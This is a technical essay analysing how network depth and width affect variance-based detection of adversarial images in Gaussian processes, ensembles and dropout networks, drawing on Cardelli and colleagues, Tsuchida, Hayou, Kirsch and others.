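Suppose a detector rejects every input with a variance above 0.030, and a clean image has a variance of 0.012. If the ratio is 3, some altered copy has a variance of 0.036, and the detector rejects it. If the ratio is 1.5, no altered copy can exceed 0.018, so the detector accepts all of them, including any that the model misclassifies. These numbers are illustrative, and a ratio of 3 is higher than any that Cardelli and colleagues computed. Their highest ratio, about 2.2, would give a variance of about 0.026, which is still below the cut-off.

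In general, a cut-off $\tau$ can catch an altered copy of $x^*$ only if

$$R(x^*) > \frac{\tau}{v(x^*)} ,$$

which is 2.5 in this example. The required ratio is lower for clean images that are already close to the cut-off. A clean variance of 0.025 requires only 1.2. With low ratios, then, the detector can only catch altered copies of images that it was already close to rejecting.

A high ratio is necessary for detection but not sufficient. The ratio describes the altered copy with the highest variance, which the model may classify correctly. With a ratio of 3, a misclassified copy might have a variance of 0.014 while a correctly classified one reaches 0.036. The misclassified copy need not have the highest variance, because the class prediction depends on the training labels and the variance does not. An attacker who knows about the detector can also look for a misclassified copy with low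 variance. A low ratio permits a firmer conclusion, because an upper bound below the cut-off proves that the detector will accept every image in $T$.

The ratio compares an image only with altered copies of itself, whereas a cut-off has to separate altered images from all clean ones. Suppose the ratio falls to 1.5 in a deeper model, but the variances of clean images also move closer together, so that nearly all of them lie between 0.011 and 0.013. The defender could then lower the cut-off to 0.014, and an altered copy at 0.018 would exceed it. Cardelli and colleagues did not report how widely variance differed among clean images at each depth, so a falling ratio suggests but does not prove that detection gets harder.

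### Limits of the experiment

In their variance analysis, Cardelli and colleagues did not run an attack, set a detection cut-off or measure a detection rate. They also did not report whether any altered copy in the three neighbourhoods was misclassified. The neighbourhoods were also small. An attack using the usual MNIST budget, which allows a change of 0.3 to every pixel, could reach images with higher variance than any in these neighbourhoods.

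They plotted a single value for each setting and did not report the gap between its upper and lower bounds. If the values are upper bounds, the low plateau is reliable, because the true ratio cannot be higher. The higher values at small depths could then be partly due to loose bounds, which would make the true drop with depth smaller than it looks.

The choice of kernel settings raises another doubt. Cardelli and colleagues took them from Lee, Bahri and colleagues, and describe two hidden layers with a weight variance of 3.19 and no bias as the best model for 1,000 training images. In Lee, Bahri and colleagues' main results, however, those values belong to the best ordinary trained network. The best Gaussian process with ReLU units had 20 layers, twice the greatest depth in the variance analysis, with a weight variance of 1.45 and a bias variance of 0.28. Cardelli and colleagues also do not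 say whether they kept these variances fixed as they changed the number of layers, so depth may not have been the only thing that varied.

The training sets were also small, using at most 2,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. More data raised the ratio and more layers lowered it. Networks in practical use tend to have both many layers and a lot of data, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger at that scale.

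Finally, the model is infinitely wide and its kernel is fixed before training, so unlike a finite network, it does not learn which features of the images to use. Cardelli and colleagues say that their analysis is exact for Gaussian processes but approximate for networks. A year later, the same four researchers and two new colleagues made a stronger statement in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019), writing that nobody can compute the size of the error for a finite network.

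### Later work by the same researchers

The group developed the method further, but its main follow-up papers address other questions. Blaas and colleagues extended the bounds to Gaussian processes that classify directly instead of by regression. They compared two ways of approximating the posterior and found that the more accurate one made predictions more robust, as did tuning the kernel's settings for longer. Patanè and colleagues added further kernels and a faster approximate kind of Gaussian process, whose robustness generally increased with the number of training images. Robustness here means the stability of the predicted class, not a higher variance ratio.

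The 2019 paper *Statistical Guarantees* studied finite Bayesian networks. It samples networks from the posterior, checks each one over a whole neighbourhood of inputs with a method for ordinary networks, and counts how many keep their prediction. The MNIST network had 512 hidden units, and a second network, for traffic signs, had one convolutional layer and one ordinary layer. The paper did not vary depth, but it found that the way of approximating the posterior affected the robustness estimates even with the same architecture and similar accuracy. With HMC, estimated robustness changed gradually as the permitted alteration grew, while with dropout it fell abruptly from 1 to 0, as though there were only one network. A test of depth in finite networks would therefore need to hold the quality of the approximation constant, or a worse approximation could look like an effect of depth.

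*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) returned to infinitely wide networks and shares two authors with the 2018 paper. It proved that if the data lie in a flat subspace of the space of all images, the gradient of the network's output, averaged over the posterior, has no component pointing out of that subspace. Individual networks drawn from the posterior can have large gradients in those directions, but they cancel on average, so the average gradient gives an attacker no direction out of the subspace. The theorem is about attacks on the classifier and does not address whether variance can detect them.

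Results for infinitely wide networks may not carry over to real ones. An earlier version of the paper reported that finite HMC networks resisted gradient attacks, but Feng and colleagues re-evaluated that result and overturned it. The theorem still holds for exact averages over infinitely wide networks, but the correction removes much of the evidence that finite networks behave the same way. The result on depth and variance also comes from an infinitely wide model, and Cardelli and colleagues did not test it on a finite one.

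## Why the variance evens out as layers are added

Cardelli and colleagues found that the variance ratio fell as they added layers, but they did not derive why. Most of the explanation follows from the kernel of their model, an infinitely wide ReLU network without biases. Each layer raises the correlation between the outputs at any two inputs, and it raises low correlations more than high ones. After many layers, all pairs of inputs have nearly the same correlation. An altered image is then about as similar to the training images as a clean one, so its variance is about the same too.

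### The kernel, layer by layer

Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the weight variance, $\sigma_b^2$ the bias variance and $m$ the number of pixels. The first layer of weights gives two images the covariance

$$K^0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x \cdot x'}{m}.$$

Each hidden layer then applies its activation function $\phi$ and a new set of random weights. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, derive the resulting recursion from the central limit theorem:

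$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big],$$

where $u$ and $u'$ are Gaussian with mean zero and the covariances of the layer below. For ReLU units the average has a closed form. If $\theta$ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between $u$ and $u'$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(u)\,\phi(u')\big] = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{K^{l-1}(x,x)\,K^{l-1}(x',x')}\;\big(\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

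For a single image, $x = x'$ and $\theta = 0$, so the average is half of $K^{l-1}(x,x)$. ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, which halves its mean square. Without biases, the variance of an input before training therefore changes by the same factor at every layer:

$$K^{l}(x,x) = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,K^{l-1}(x,x).$$

A weight variance of 2 keeps the prior variance constant as layers are added. The MNIST experiment uses 3.19, which multiplies the prior variance by 67 between one layer and ten. If the model has no noise term, the posterior variance grows by the same factor. A cut-off of 0.030 for a one-layer model would then correspond to about 2.0 for a ten-layer model, even if nothing else changed, so a defender has to set a new cut-off for each depth.

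### What each layer does to a correlation

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations cancels the weight variance and leaves a rule for the correlation $c = \cos\theta$ alone:

$$c \;\longmapsto\; f(c) = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

Two images with a correlation of 0.5 have a correlation of 0.609 after one layer. The next four layers raise it to 0.684, 0.738, 0.779 and 0.810, and after ten layers it is about 0.90.

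The correlation rises because ReLU outputs are never negative. Suppose $u$ and $u'$ are independent, so that $c = 0$. Their outputs are also independent, but both have a positive average, so the average product of the outputs is positive. The next layer's covariance depends on this average product because its weights have mean zero. One layer raises the correlation from 0 to $1/\pi$, or about 0.318, and raises a correlation of $-1$ to 0.

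Niu, Anitescu and Chen (2023) prove that this happens for every pair, in the appendix of *Graph Neural Network-Inspired Kernels for Gaussian Processes in Semi-Supervised Learning*, a paper on a different kind of network. The slope of the map is $(\pi-\theta)/\pi$, which lies between 0 and 1, so a layer always brings two different correlations closer together. The map also raises every correlation below 1 and leaves a correlation of exactly 1 unchanged.

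### How fast near and far pairs become alike

As $c$ approaches 1, the angle goes to zero and the slope goes to 1, so each further layer changes the correlation less. For small angles, a layer reduces $1-c$ by about $\theta^3/(3\pi)$. Since $1-c$ is itself about $\theta^2/2$, each layer adds about $1/(3\pi)$, or 0.106, to $1/\theta$. After $L$ layers,

$$\theta_L \approx \frac{\theta_0}{1 + \theta_0 L/(3\pi)} .$$

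When $L$ is large, the 1 in the denominator no longer matters and the starting angle cancels. This leaves $\theta_L \approx 3\pi/L$, and so

$$1-c_L \approx \frac{9\pi^2}{2L^2}.$$

Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019) proved this limit in *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training*. It is the same for every pair of inputs whose correlation is not already 1. For example, three pairs with starting correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.95 have $1-c$ values of 1, 0.5 and 0.05. After a hundred layers, these values are about 0.0036, 0.0035 and 0.0025, so the ratio of the largest to the smallest has fallen from 20 to about 1.4.

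Under this approximation, an initial angle $\theta_0$ halves after about $3\pi/\theta_0$ layers, which is 9 layers for a correlation of 0.5, 30 for 0.95 and 67 for 0.99. Very similar images therefore keep their advantage over dissimilar ones for much longer than ten layers.

### From equal correlations to equal variances

Suppose the network is so deep that every pair of distinct inputs has the same correlation, $1-\varepsilon$. Take $N$ training inputs and a new input, all with a variance of 1 before training. In the noise-free formula for the posterior variance, every training input gets the same weight, $(1-\varepsilon)/(\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)N)$, and the variance at the new input is

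$$v = 1 - \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 N}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)N} = \frac{\varepsilon\,\big(1+(1-\varepsilon)N\big)}{\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)N}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for every new input. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 training images, every new image has a variance of 0.01001, whether it is clean, altered or pure noise. The training data determine the part of the function that all inputs share, but each new input keeps its own uncertainty of about $\varepsilon$. The ratio of altered to clean variance is therefore 1, and no cut-off can separate altered images from clean ones.

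The correlations are never exactly equal at a finite depth, but the differences between them shrink like $1/L^3$ while $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/L^2$. For a fixed set of distinct images, the differences therefore become negligible relative to $\varepsilon$ as the depth $L$ grows, and the ratio tends to 1.

This assumes that all images have the same length, as they did in the MNIST experiment after rescaling. Otherwise the variance is proportional to the squared length, and the ratio of variances tends to the ratio of squared lengths. If an alteration brightened an image enough to raise its squared length by 10%, the ratio of variances would tend to 1.10, and the detector would be measuring brightness.

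The mean prediction also evens out. With equal weights on all training inputs, the prediction for every new image tends to the average of the training targets, so in this limit the model can no longer separate the classes. A model that still classifies well has not reached this limit, but it may be close, because noise-free inference can use very small differences in correlation.

### One training image, then two

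With a single training image, the simplest case, the variance is $1-c^2$, where $c$ is the test image's correlation with the training image. Suppose $c$ is 0.95 for the clean image and 0.90 for the altered one, as in the earlier example, and the weight variance is 2.

| Layers | Correlation, clean | Correlation, altered | Variance, clean | Variance, altered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.098 | 0.190 | 1.95 |
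| 1 | 0.953 | 0.910 | 0.091 | 0.173 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0.973 | 0.956 | 0.054 | 0.086 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 1.14 |

The ratio falls at every step, which matches the direction of the MNIST result, but it falls slowly. Cardelli and colleagues saw a rapid drop and then a plateau within ten layers, which a single training image does not explain.

Suppose two training images have a correlation of 0.5, and the clean image lies halfway between them, with a correlation of 0.87 to each. The altered image has a correlation of 0.95 with the clean image, but the change is in a direction that neither training image contains, so its correlation with each of them is 0.82. If the two training images have a correlation $r$ with each other after some number of layers, and each has a correlation $k$ with the new image, the variance is $1 - 2k^2/(1+r)$.

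| Layers | Variance, clean | Variance, altered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.112 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.114 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.111 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.100 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 1.3 |

More than half of the total fall happens between one layer and two, and the curve then flattens. Over the first few layers, the clean image's variance rises while the altered image's variance hardly changes. With no hidden layers, the kernel is linear, and the clean image's variance is exactly zero because the image is a weighted sum of the two training images. Each added layer makes the model less linear, so the output halfway between the two training images becomes harder to predict from the outputs at those images.

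This could explain the rapid drop on MNIST if clean digits are close to weighted sums of training digits and altered patches are not. It would also fit the finding that the ratio rose with the number of training images, since more images make such sums more accurate. Cardelli and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two-image example has far simpler geometry than a set of digits.

### Posterior functions that become constant

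*Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* (Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) proves a theorem about the whole function rather than one input at a time. As the number of layers goes to infinity, a function drawn from the Gaussian process becomes constant over any set of inputs of equal length, both before and after training. If every plausible function is constant over these inputs, the variance must be the same for all of them.

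The theorem applies to fully connected networks with leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by a small factor, or by zero in the case of ordinary ReLU. The weights must have mean zero and a variance of 2, which for ReLU keeps the kernel from growing or vanishing. The result for trained models also requires some Gaussian noise in the labels, however little. Without noise, every plausible function has to pass exactly through the training labels, so it cannot be constant if the labels differ.

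The formula for equal correlations shows what the noise does. If the noise has variance $\sigma_n^2$, the posterior variance at every new input tends to

$$\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_n^2 + N}$$

as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. This is the uncertainty about a single unknown number after $N$ noisy measurements. The model treats every label as a measurement of the same constant.

The MNIST experiment does not meet the theorem's conditions, because at a weight variance of 3.19 the kernel grows without limit. The argument from correlations still applies, since the weight variance cancels out of the correlation map. The theorem also concerns infinite depth and gives no rate of convergence, so it does not show how close a ten-layer model is to having constant functions.

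Tsuchida and colleagues illustrated the effect with Gaussian processes of up to 100 layers, which they trained to predict a curve from noisy points on a circle. With ReLU, the fit became too flat as they added layers, and both training and test error rose. More layers were not always worse on real data. Of five small regression datasets, the best ReLU model had 2 layers on two of them and 4, 7 and 32 layers on the other three.

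### Order, chaos and the edge between them

The result changes if the network has biases or a different activation function. The theory is simplest for bounded functions such as tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. For these, an input's own variance quickly settles at a fixed value $q$, whatever the input. A correlation of 1 always stays at 1, and what happens to a correlation just below 1 depends on the slope of the correlation map there:

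$$\chi = \sigma_w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q}\,z)^2\big],$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable.

If $\chi$ is below 1, small differences between inputs shrink at every layer and all correlations tend to 1. Bahri and colleagues call this the ordered phase. If $\chi$ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase. Small differences grow, and even very similar inputs drift apart until every pair reaches the same correlation $c^*$, which is below 1. The boundary between the two phases, where $\chi = 1$, is called the edge of chaos. Large biases push a network towards the ordered phase because all inputs share them, while large weights push it towards the chaotic phase.

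In both phases the approach to the limit is exponential. The depth scale $\xi$ is the number of layers over which the remaining distance to the limit shrinks by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. In the ordered phase it is

$$\xi = -\frac{1}{\ln \chi},$$

which is 9.5 layers for $\chi = 0.9$ and 99.5 layers for $\chi = 0.99$. In the chaotic phase the slope at $c^*$ takes the place of $\chi$. At the edge the depth scale is infinite, and correlations approach 1 by a power law. ReLU is unbounded, but it fits the same scheme with $\chi = \sigma_w^2/2$. As *Dropout Universality* (2026) points out, its variances and correlations share one depth scale.

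Correlations approach 1 fastest in the ordered phase, but if the model has no noise term, the variance ratio still settles at a value above 1. Close to the limit, each layer multiplies every $1-c$ by nearly the same factor $\chi$, so the variances shrink while their ratio barely changes. The ordered phase is therefore not the worst for a detector that uses this ratio.

For example, the 20-layer ReLU Gaussian process that Lee, Bahri and colleagues found best for 1,000 MNIST training images is in the ordered phase. Its weight variance of 1.45 and bias variance of 0.28 give $\chi = 0.725$ and a depth scale of 3.1 layers. Niu and colleagues prove that every entry of such a kernel tends to $\sigma_b^2/(1-\sigma_w^2/2)$ as layers are added, which here is 1.02. After 20 layers, at most 0.16% of the original $1-c$ remains, so two images that began with a correlation of 0.5 end above 0.999. The model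 still classified 92.8% of the test images correctly. With these settings, the ratio in the example with one training image would level off at about 1.71 instead of falling to 1.

The differences that produce that plateau shrink exponentially as layers are added, so any fixed amount of noise eventually exceeds them and the ratio tends to 1.

In the chaotic phase, the ratio tends to 1 exponentially fast, even without noise. Every pair has the same correlation $c^*$, so the formula for equal correlations applies with $\varepsilon = 1-c^*$. If $c^*$ is 0.2 and there are 1,000 training images, every new image has a variance of 0.801, down from 1 before training. The predictive variance therefore remains high for all new images, both clean and altered.

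### Smoother activation functions

GELU and ELU are smooth alternatives to ReLU. GELU multiplies each value by the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is smaller, and ELU replaces negative values with $e^z - 1$. Tsuchida and colleagues found that both can avoid the single fixed point at a correlation of 1. With no biases, and a weight variance chosen to keep the average length of the signal the same from layer to layer, the slope of the correlation map exceeds 1 at some angles, so the proof that all correlations tend to 1 fails. Correlations in random finite networks with 3,000 units per layer closely matched the predictions. In the curve-fitting test, GELU models overfitted as they got deeper, whereas ReLU models had underfitted.

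This keeps the plausible functions from becoming constant, but it does not preserve the variance signal. The slope is at its maximum at $c = 1$, so if it exceeds 1 anywhere, it exceeds 1 there, which defines the chaotic phase. Positive correlations below 1 then all converge to the same $c^*$, and the variances even out again, this time at a high level. Overfitting is consistent with this, since a model in which all inputs are equally dissimilar can learn little about one from another. Tsuchida and colleagues did not calculate variance ratios.

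Smooth activation functions help at the edge of chaos. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau proved that for tanh, ELU and similar functions, $1-c$ falls like $\beta/L$, more slowly than the $1/L^2$ of ReLU. $\beta$ grows as the bias variance shrinks, and is about 50 for tanh with a bias standard deviation of 0.05. In the example with one training image, after a hundred layers $1-c$ would fall from 0.05 to about 0.045 for the clean image, and from 0.10 to about 0.083 for the altered one. The variance ratio would still be about 1.8, compared with 1.14 for ReLU. Hayou and colleagues recommend such priors for Bayesian networks, to keep the plausible functions from degenerating.

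In the same paper, networks with 200 layers of 300 units learned MNIST only if their initial weights were on the edge. ReLU networks initialized there reached 93.6% accuracy, tanh networks 97.2% and ELU networks 97.6%, but all three stayed at about 10%, which is chance, when initialized in the ordered phase. Very deep networks that train successfully are therefore more likely to start near the edge, where variances even out slowly.

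### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so that the layer only has to supply a correction. Most very deep image classifiers, including ResNets, have them. For ReLU without biases, the correlation then moves only part of the way to $f(c)$:

$$c \;\longmapsto\; c + s\,\big(f(c)-c\big), \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_w^2/2}{1+\sigma_w^2/2}.$$

With a weight variance of 2, $s$ is one half, so two residual layers have about the same effect as one ordinary layer. Hayou and colleagues proved that the correlation still approaches 1 at a rate of $1/L^2$ and only the constant changes, so simple residual connections of this kind delay the evening-out but don't prevent it.

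Shrinking the corrections helps much more. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the correction in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. They study the neural tangent kernel, which describes how an infinitely wide network learns by gradient descent. With ordinary residual connections, this kernel approaches an uninformative limit at a rate of $\log(L)/L$, and the scaling slows this to $1/\log L$. The scaling also slows the correlation map, so that at a weight variance of 2, a hundred scaled layers move a correlation about as far as four ordinary ones.

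The next table applies these formulas to the example with one training image, where the ratio starts at 1.95. It assumes that there is no noise and that, in networks with biases, each input's own variance has already settled.

| Infinitely wide network | Ratio after 100 layers |
|---|---|
| ReLU, no biases | 1.14 |
| ReLU, no biases, residual connections | 1.25 |
| ReLU, no biases, scaled residual connections | about 1.8 |
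| ReLU, weight variance 1.45, bias variance 0.28 | 1.71 |
| Tanh at the edge of chaos, $\beta = 50$ | about 1.8 |
| Tanh well inside the chaotic phase | 1.00 |

The ReLU network with biases keeps its ratio only in exact arithmetic, because by then the variances are around $10^{-15}$. But the other rows still show that the effect of depth on the variance differs between networks, even in the infinite-width theory. The MNIST experiment used a ReLU network without biases or residual connections, which is one of the networks in which the signal fades fastest.

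A similar effect can occur in deep Gaussian processes, where each layer is a Gaussian process but the whole model is not. Kozdoba and Mannor (2026) study these models in *How Deep Are Deep GPs, Really?* Each layer's kernel has a bandwidth, the distance over which its outputs stay similar. If the bandwidth is above a sharp threshold, which grows like the square root of the dimension, the functions become constant as layers are added. Below the threshold, they converge to a distribution that is not constant. This result is about the model before training, and Kozdoba and Mannor do not derive a posterior variance from it.

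### Finite width and learning

Real networks have layers of finite width, and the error of the infinite-width theory grows with the ratio of depth to width. Bahri and colleagues calculate this error for a simplified network with no activation function. If the network has $L$ layers of $n$ units each, the average fourth power of a signal is $(1+2/n)^L$ times its infinite-width value. For ten layers, it is 22% higher with 100 units per layer and 2% higher with 1,000.

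In narrow networks the error can make inputs even more alike. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026), finite width moves the edge of chaos. A network with 64 units per layer and weights at the infinite-width edge is in the ordered phase, and over a hundred layers it shrinks the distance between two inputs by a factor of 14. These calculations are for fully connected networks with random weights, and training changes the weights.

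Training can overcome the loss of information in very deep networks. Hayou and colleagues' paper on the neural tangent kernel compared ordinary training on MNIST with the fixed-kernel solution for infinitely wide networks. With 30 layers and weights initialized at the edge of chaos, a plain ReLU network reached 97.6% accuracy by ordinary training and 97.0% with the fixed kernel. With 300 layers, the fixed kernel did no better than chance for any architecture or choice of initial weights, while ordinary training still gave 98.1% for the plain ReLU network and 98.4% for the one with scaled residual connections. The fixed kernel used only 10,000 training images, but that cannot explain its failure, since the same number was enough at 30 layers. Finite networks learn features that a fixed kernel lacks, so their predictive variance may not follow the infinite-width formulas either.

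## What trained networks show when size or depth changes

The Gaussian process calculations describe the effect of adding layers to an infinitely wide network. A real network can grow in depth or in width, and either change adds parameters. In a fully connected network with $n$ units per hidden layer, each extra layer adds about $n^2$ weights, and doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights between hidden layers. A finding that "larger" networks have less uncertainty may therefore have nothing to do with depth, and the clearest evidence for it comes from experiments that changed only the width.

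### Wider networks, less disagreement

A larger network can fit the same data in more ways, so one would expect it to have more epistemic uncertainty. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) tested this in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* on fully connected networks, all with two hidden layers. They varied the number of units per layer and the number of training images, and measured mutual information for ensembles of ten networks and for dropout with 30 runs per image.

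On MNIST, mutual information fell as the layers got wider, for any given training set and with both methods. On CIFAR-10, the result depended on the amount of data. Mutual information was low for large networks trained on little data, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected a peak, and this is the "hole" in their title. The large networks had still learned the task, and for a given training set they were usually more accurate than the small ones.

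Fellaji and Pennerath then used mutual information to detect foreign images, which belong to none of the training classes. They tested the MNIST networks on clothing pictures and the CIFAR-10 networks on photographed house numbers. For the CIFAR-10 networks, the AUROC fell below 0.5 when large networks were trained on little data, so the networks' predictions disagreed less on house numbers than on CIFAR-10 photographs. It also fell below 0.5 for small networks trained on a lot of data, a result Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain. Large networks trained on a lot of data detected foreign images well, so width alone did not cause the failure.

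The amount of training data also mattered in a test that used the same architecture throughout, an ensemble of ten ResNet-18s. When the ensemble was trained on many images, mutual information was clearly higher for the test photographs it misclassified than for those it classified correctly, but with few training images it was about the same for both. Below about a thousand training images, mutual information even rose as the researchers added data.

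A follow-up, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024), found that epistemic uncertainty also falls as model size grows in ensembles, dropout networks and evidential networks (which are trained to output their own uncertainty). It states as a principle that a model should have at least as much epistemic uncertainty as any smaller model obtained by fixing some of its weights. The principle also applies to depth, because the weights of an extra ReLU layer can be fixed so that it passes every value through unchanged. Fellaji and colleagues attribute the violations to poor approximations of the posterior and propose a training loss that restores the expected trend.

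Poor approximation may well be the cause, but exact inference can violate the principle too. In the earlier Gaussian process example with one training image, the clean image's variance fell as layers were added, even though the posterior was exact. Fellaji and colleagues' argument for mutual information holds only on average over the possible values of the extra weights, and they concede that this average is not very useful for comparing two particular models.

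### Averaging inside a wide network

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation for the effect of width. Suppose a defender trains several ensembles and measures how much their averaged predictions differ. If each ensemble has $M$ independently trained members, the variance between ensembles on an input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{ensemble average at } x) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{single network at } x)}{M} .$$

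As the ensemble size $M$ grows, the ensembles all approach the same average and the variance between them goes to zero. The members still disagree, but comparing only the averages hides their disagreement. Kirsch hypothesizes that something similar happens inside a wide network, because its layers add up contributions from many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles.

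Kirsch demonstrated the explicit version with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10. (They are Wide-ResNet-28-1 models according to the text, but ResNet-50s according to a figure caption.) The networks can form 24 groups of one, 12 groups of two, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups got larger, the mutual information between them on house numbers shrank, and the AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs slowly fell.

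Kirsch attributes the lower AUROC to the shrinking uncertainty, but noisier variance estimates could also explain it. According to the formula, averaging divides the variance by the same $M$ for every input, so it doesn't change how the inputs rank. But the number of groups also fell from 24 to two, and a variance estimated from two values is very noisy. If the predictions are roughly Gaussian, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 141% of the true variance with two groups and 29% with 24. This noise would alter the ranking even if averaging did no harm. Separating the two effects would require keeping the number of groups fixed. Kirsch did this in a small curve-fitting problem, using ten groups of up to 64 networks. The uncertainty still shrank, but that experiment did not test detection.

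It is less certain whether single networks average internally. Kirsch extracted sub-networks from one wide network and found that they disagreed about as much as separately trained networks. This is consistent with the hypothesis but, as Kirsch says, does not prove it. Kirsch also speculates about a link to the theory of infinitely wide networks trained by gradient descent, which would all end up computing the same function. They would do so only if they all started from the same function, such as zero. With ordinary random starting weights, some of the initial randomness remains away from the training data, so the variance there stays positive.

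### A lower level with a slightly better ranking

To test the effect of width, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST. Each network had two hidden layers, and the narrowest had 64 units in the first and 32 in the second. The table gives the average mutual information on digits and on pictures of clothing, their ratio, and the AUROC for separating the two.

| Width | Digits | Clothing | Ratio | AUROC |
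|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 0.824 |
| ×4 | 0.023 | 0.192 | 8.2 | 0.840 |
| ×32 | 0.011 | 0.110 | 10.0 | 0.847 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 0.848 |

Mutual information fell by about three quarters on digits and by only half on clothing, yet the AUROC rose slightly. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so lower scores need not reduce it if clothing images still tend to score higher than digits. Detection improved even though the difference between the two averages nearly halved, from 0.188 to 0.100. Fellaji and Pennerath had used that difference as one sign of trouble.

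A fixed cut-off can fail when the networks get wider. Suppose a defender sets it at 0.15 for the narrowest ensemble, well above the average digit's score and below the average clothing picture's. On the widest ensemble, the average clothing picture scores 0.110, so the detector would accept it. A defender who switches to a wider network therefore has to recalibrate the cut-off on clean digits, which would fix the problem because the ranking is still good.

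Simple internal averaging does not seem to fully explain the drop in scores. Averaging independent parts would lower the scores on digits and clothing by about the same factor, and would keep lowering them as the network widened. Instead, the scores on digits fell about twice as much as those on clothing, which stopped falling at 32 times the original width. Ensembles approaching an infinitely wide limit with positive variance would be expected to show such a plateau.

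Predictive entropy did slightly better than mutual information at every width, with an AUROC of 0.833 for the narrowest ensemble and 0.851 for the widest. Mutual information was also fairly high on ambiguous digits, where Smith and Gal hoped it would stay low. In Kirsch's results, its average on Dirty-MNIST, a set with many such digits, was between 73% and 80% of its average on clothing pictures. At any of these widths, a detector that rejects most clothing pictures would probably reject many ambiguous digits too.

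Large language models show a similar split between level and ranking. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) compared models of similar size, mostly in pairs, and measured how much pooling their predictions reduced the loss. This reduction, which is zero when the models agree, shrank slowly as the models grew, in proportion to $N^{-\gamma}$ for $N$ parameters, with $\gamma$ between about 0.08 and 0.20. At those rates, a tenfold increase in parameters lowers disagreement by 17% to 37%.

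The models' total avoidable error shrank faster than their disagreement did, so disagreement accounted for a growing share of it. The size of that growth depends on an uncertain estimate of how much error is unavoidable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also used a larger model as a reference to estimate the error on individual pieces of text. Among the larger models, disagreement predicted this error better than the entropy of a single model did. Here too, the level of disagreement fell while its ability to rank texts by error improved. The study sorts models by parameter count, so it does not separate depth from width, and it did not test attacks.

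Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also stress that in any ensemble, errors shared by all members produce no disagreement. This is the central problem for adversarial examples, because different models often make the same mistake on the same altered image, as Goodfellow and colleagues found.

### Adding layers at a fixed width

In an appendix to *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato (2020) fitted curves to five small datasets with a single input variable, using networks with one, two or three hidden layers of 100 units. They compared ensembles of 20 networks, dropout, and mean-field variational inference, which treats every weight as independent. They judged the results from plots of the error bars and did not compute a detection score.

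| Method | Between clusters of data | Beyond the data |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Grew with depth | Grew with depth |
| Dropout | Too small at every depth | Shrank with depth |
| Mean-field variational | Too small at every depth | Grew with depth |

Ensembles of deeper networks showed more uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues explain that deeper networks can represent a wider range of functions and so have more opportunities to disagree. On one dataset with two input variables, however, three-layer ensembles showed little extra uncertainty between the clusters. The paper's own method, which makes a prediction after each layer of a single network and measures how much these predictions differ, also benefited from depth. Its uncertainty between clusters was noticeably smaller with 5 layers than with 10 or 15.

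In mean-field networks, the growth in predictive variance away from the data may come partly from the prior. Antorán and colleagues gave every weight a prior variance of 1, whatever the width. With 100 ReLU units per layer, each additional layer multiplies the predictive variance before training by about 50. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) warn about this choice in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. Their example network, with four hidden layers of 50 units, has a predictive standard deviation of about 1,000 before training.

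### Why dropout misses uncertainty between clusters

Foong and colleagues proved that networks with a single hidden layer cannot show extra uncertainty between clusters if they use dropout or mean-field inference. The dropout case is short. If dropout leaves the inputs alone, the values $a_i(x)$ entering the hidden units are fixed, and only the output weights $w_i$ and the bias $b$ can vary. These vary independently, so

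$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(a_i(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b] .$$

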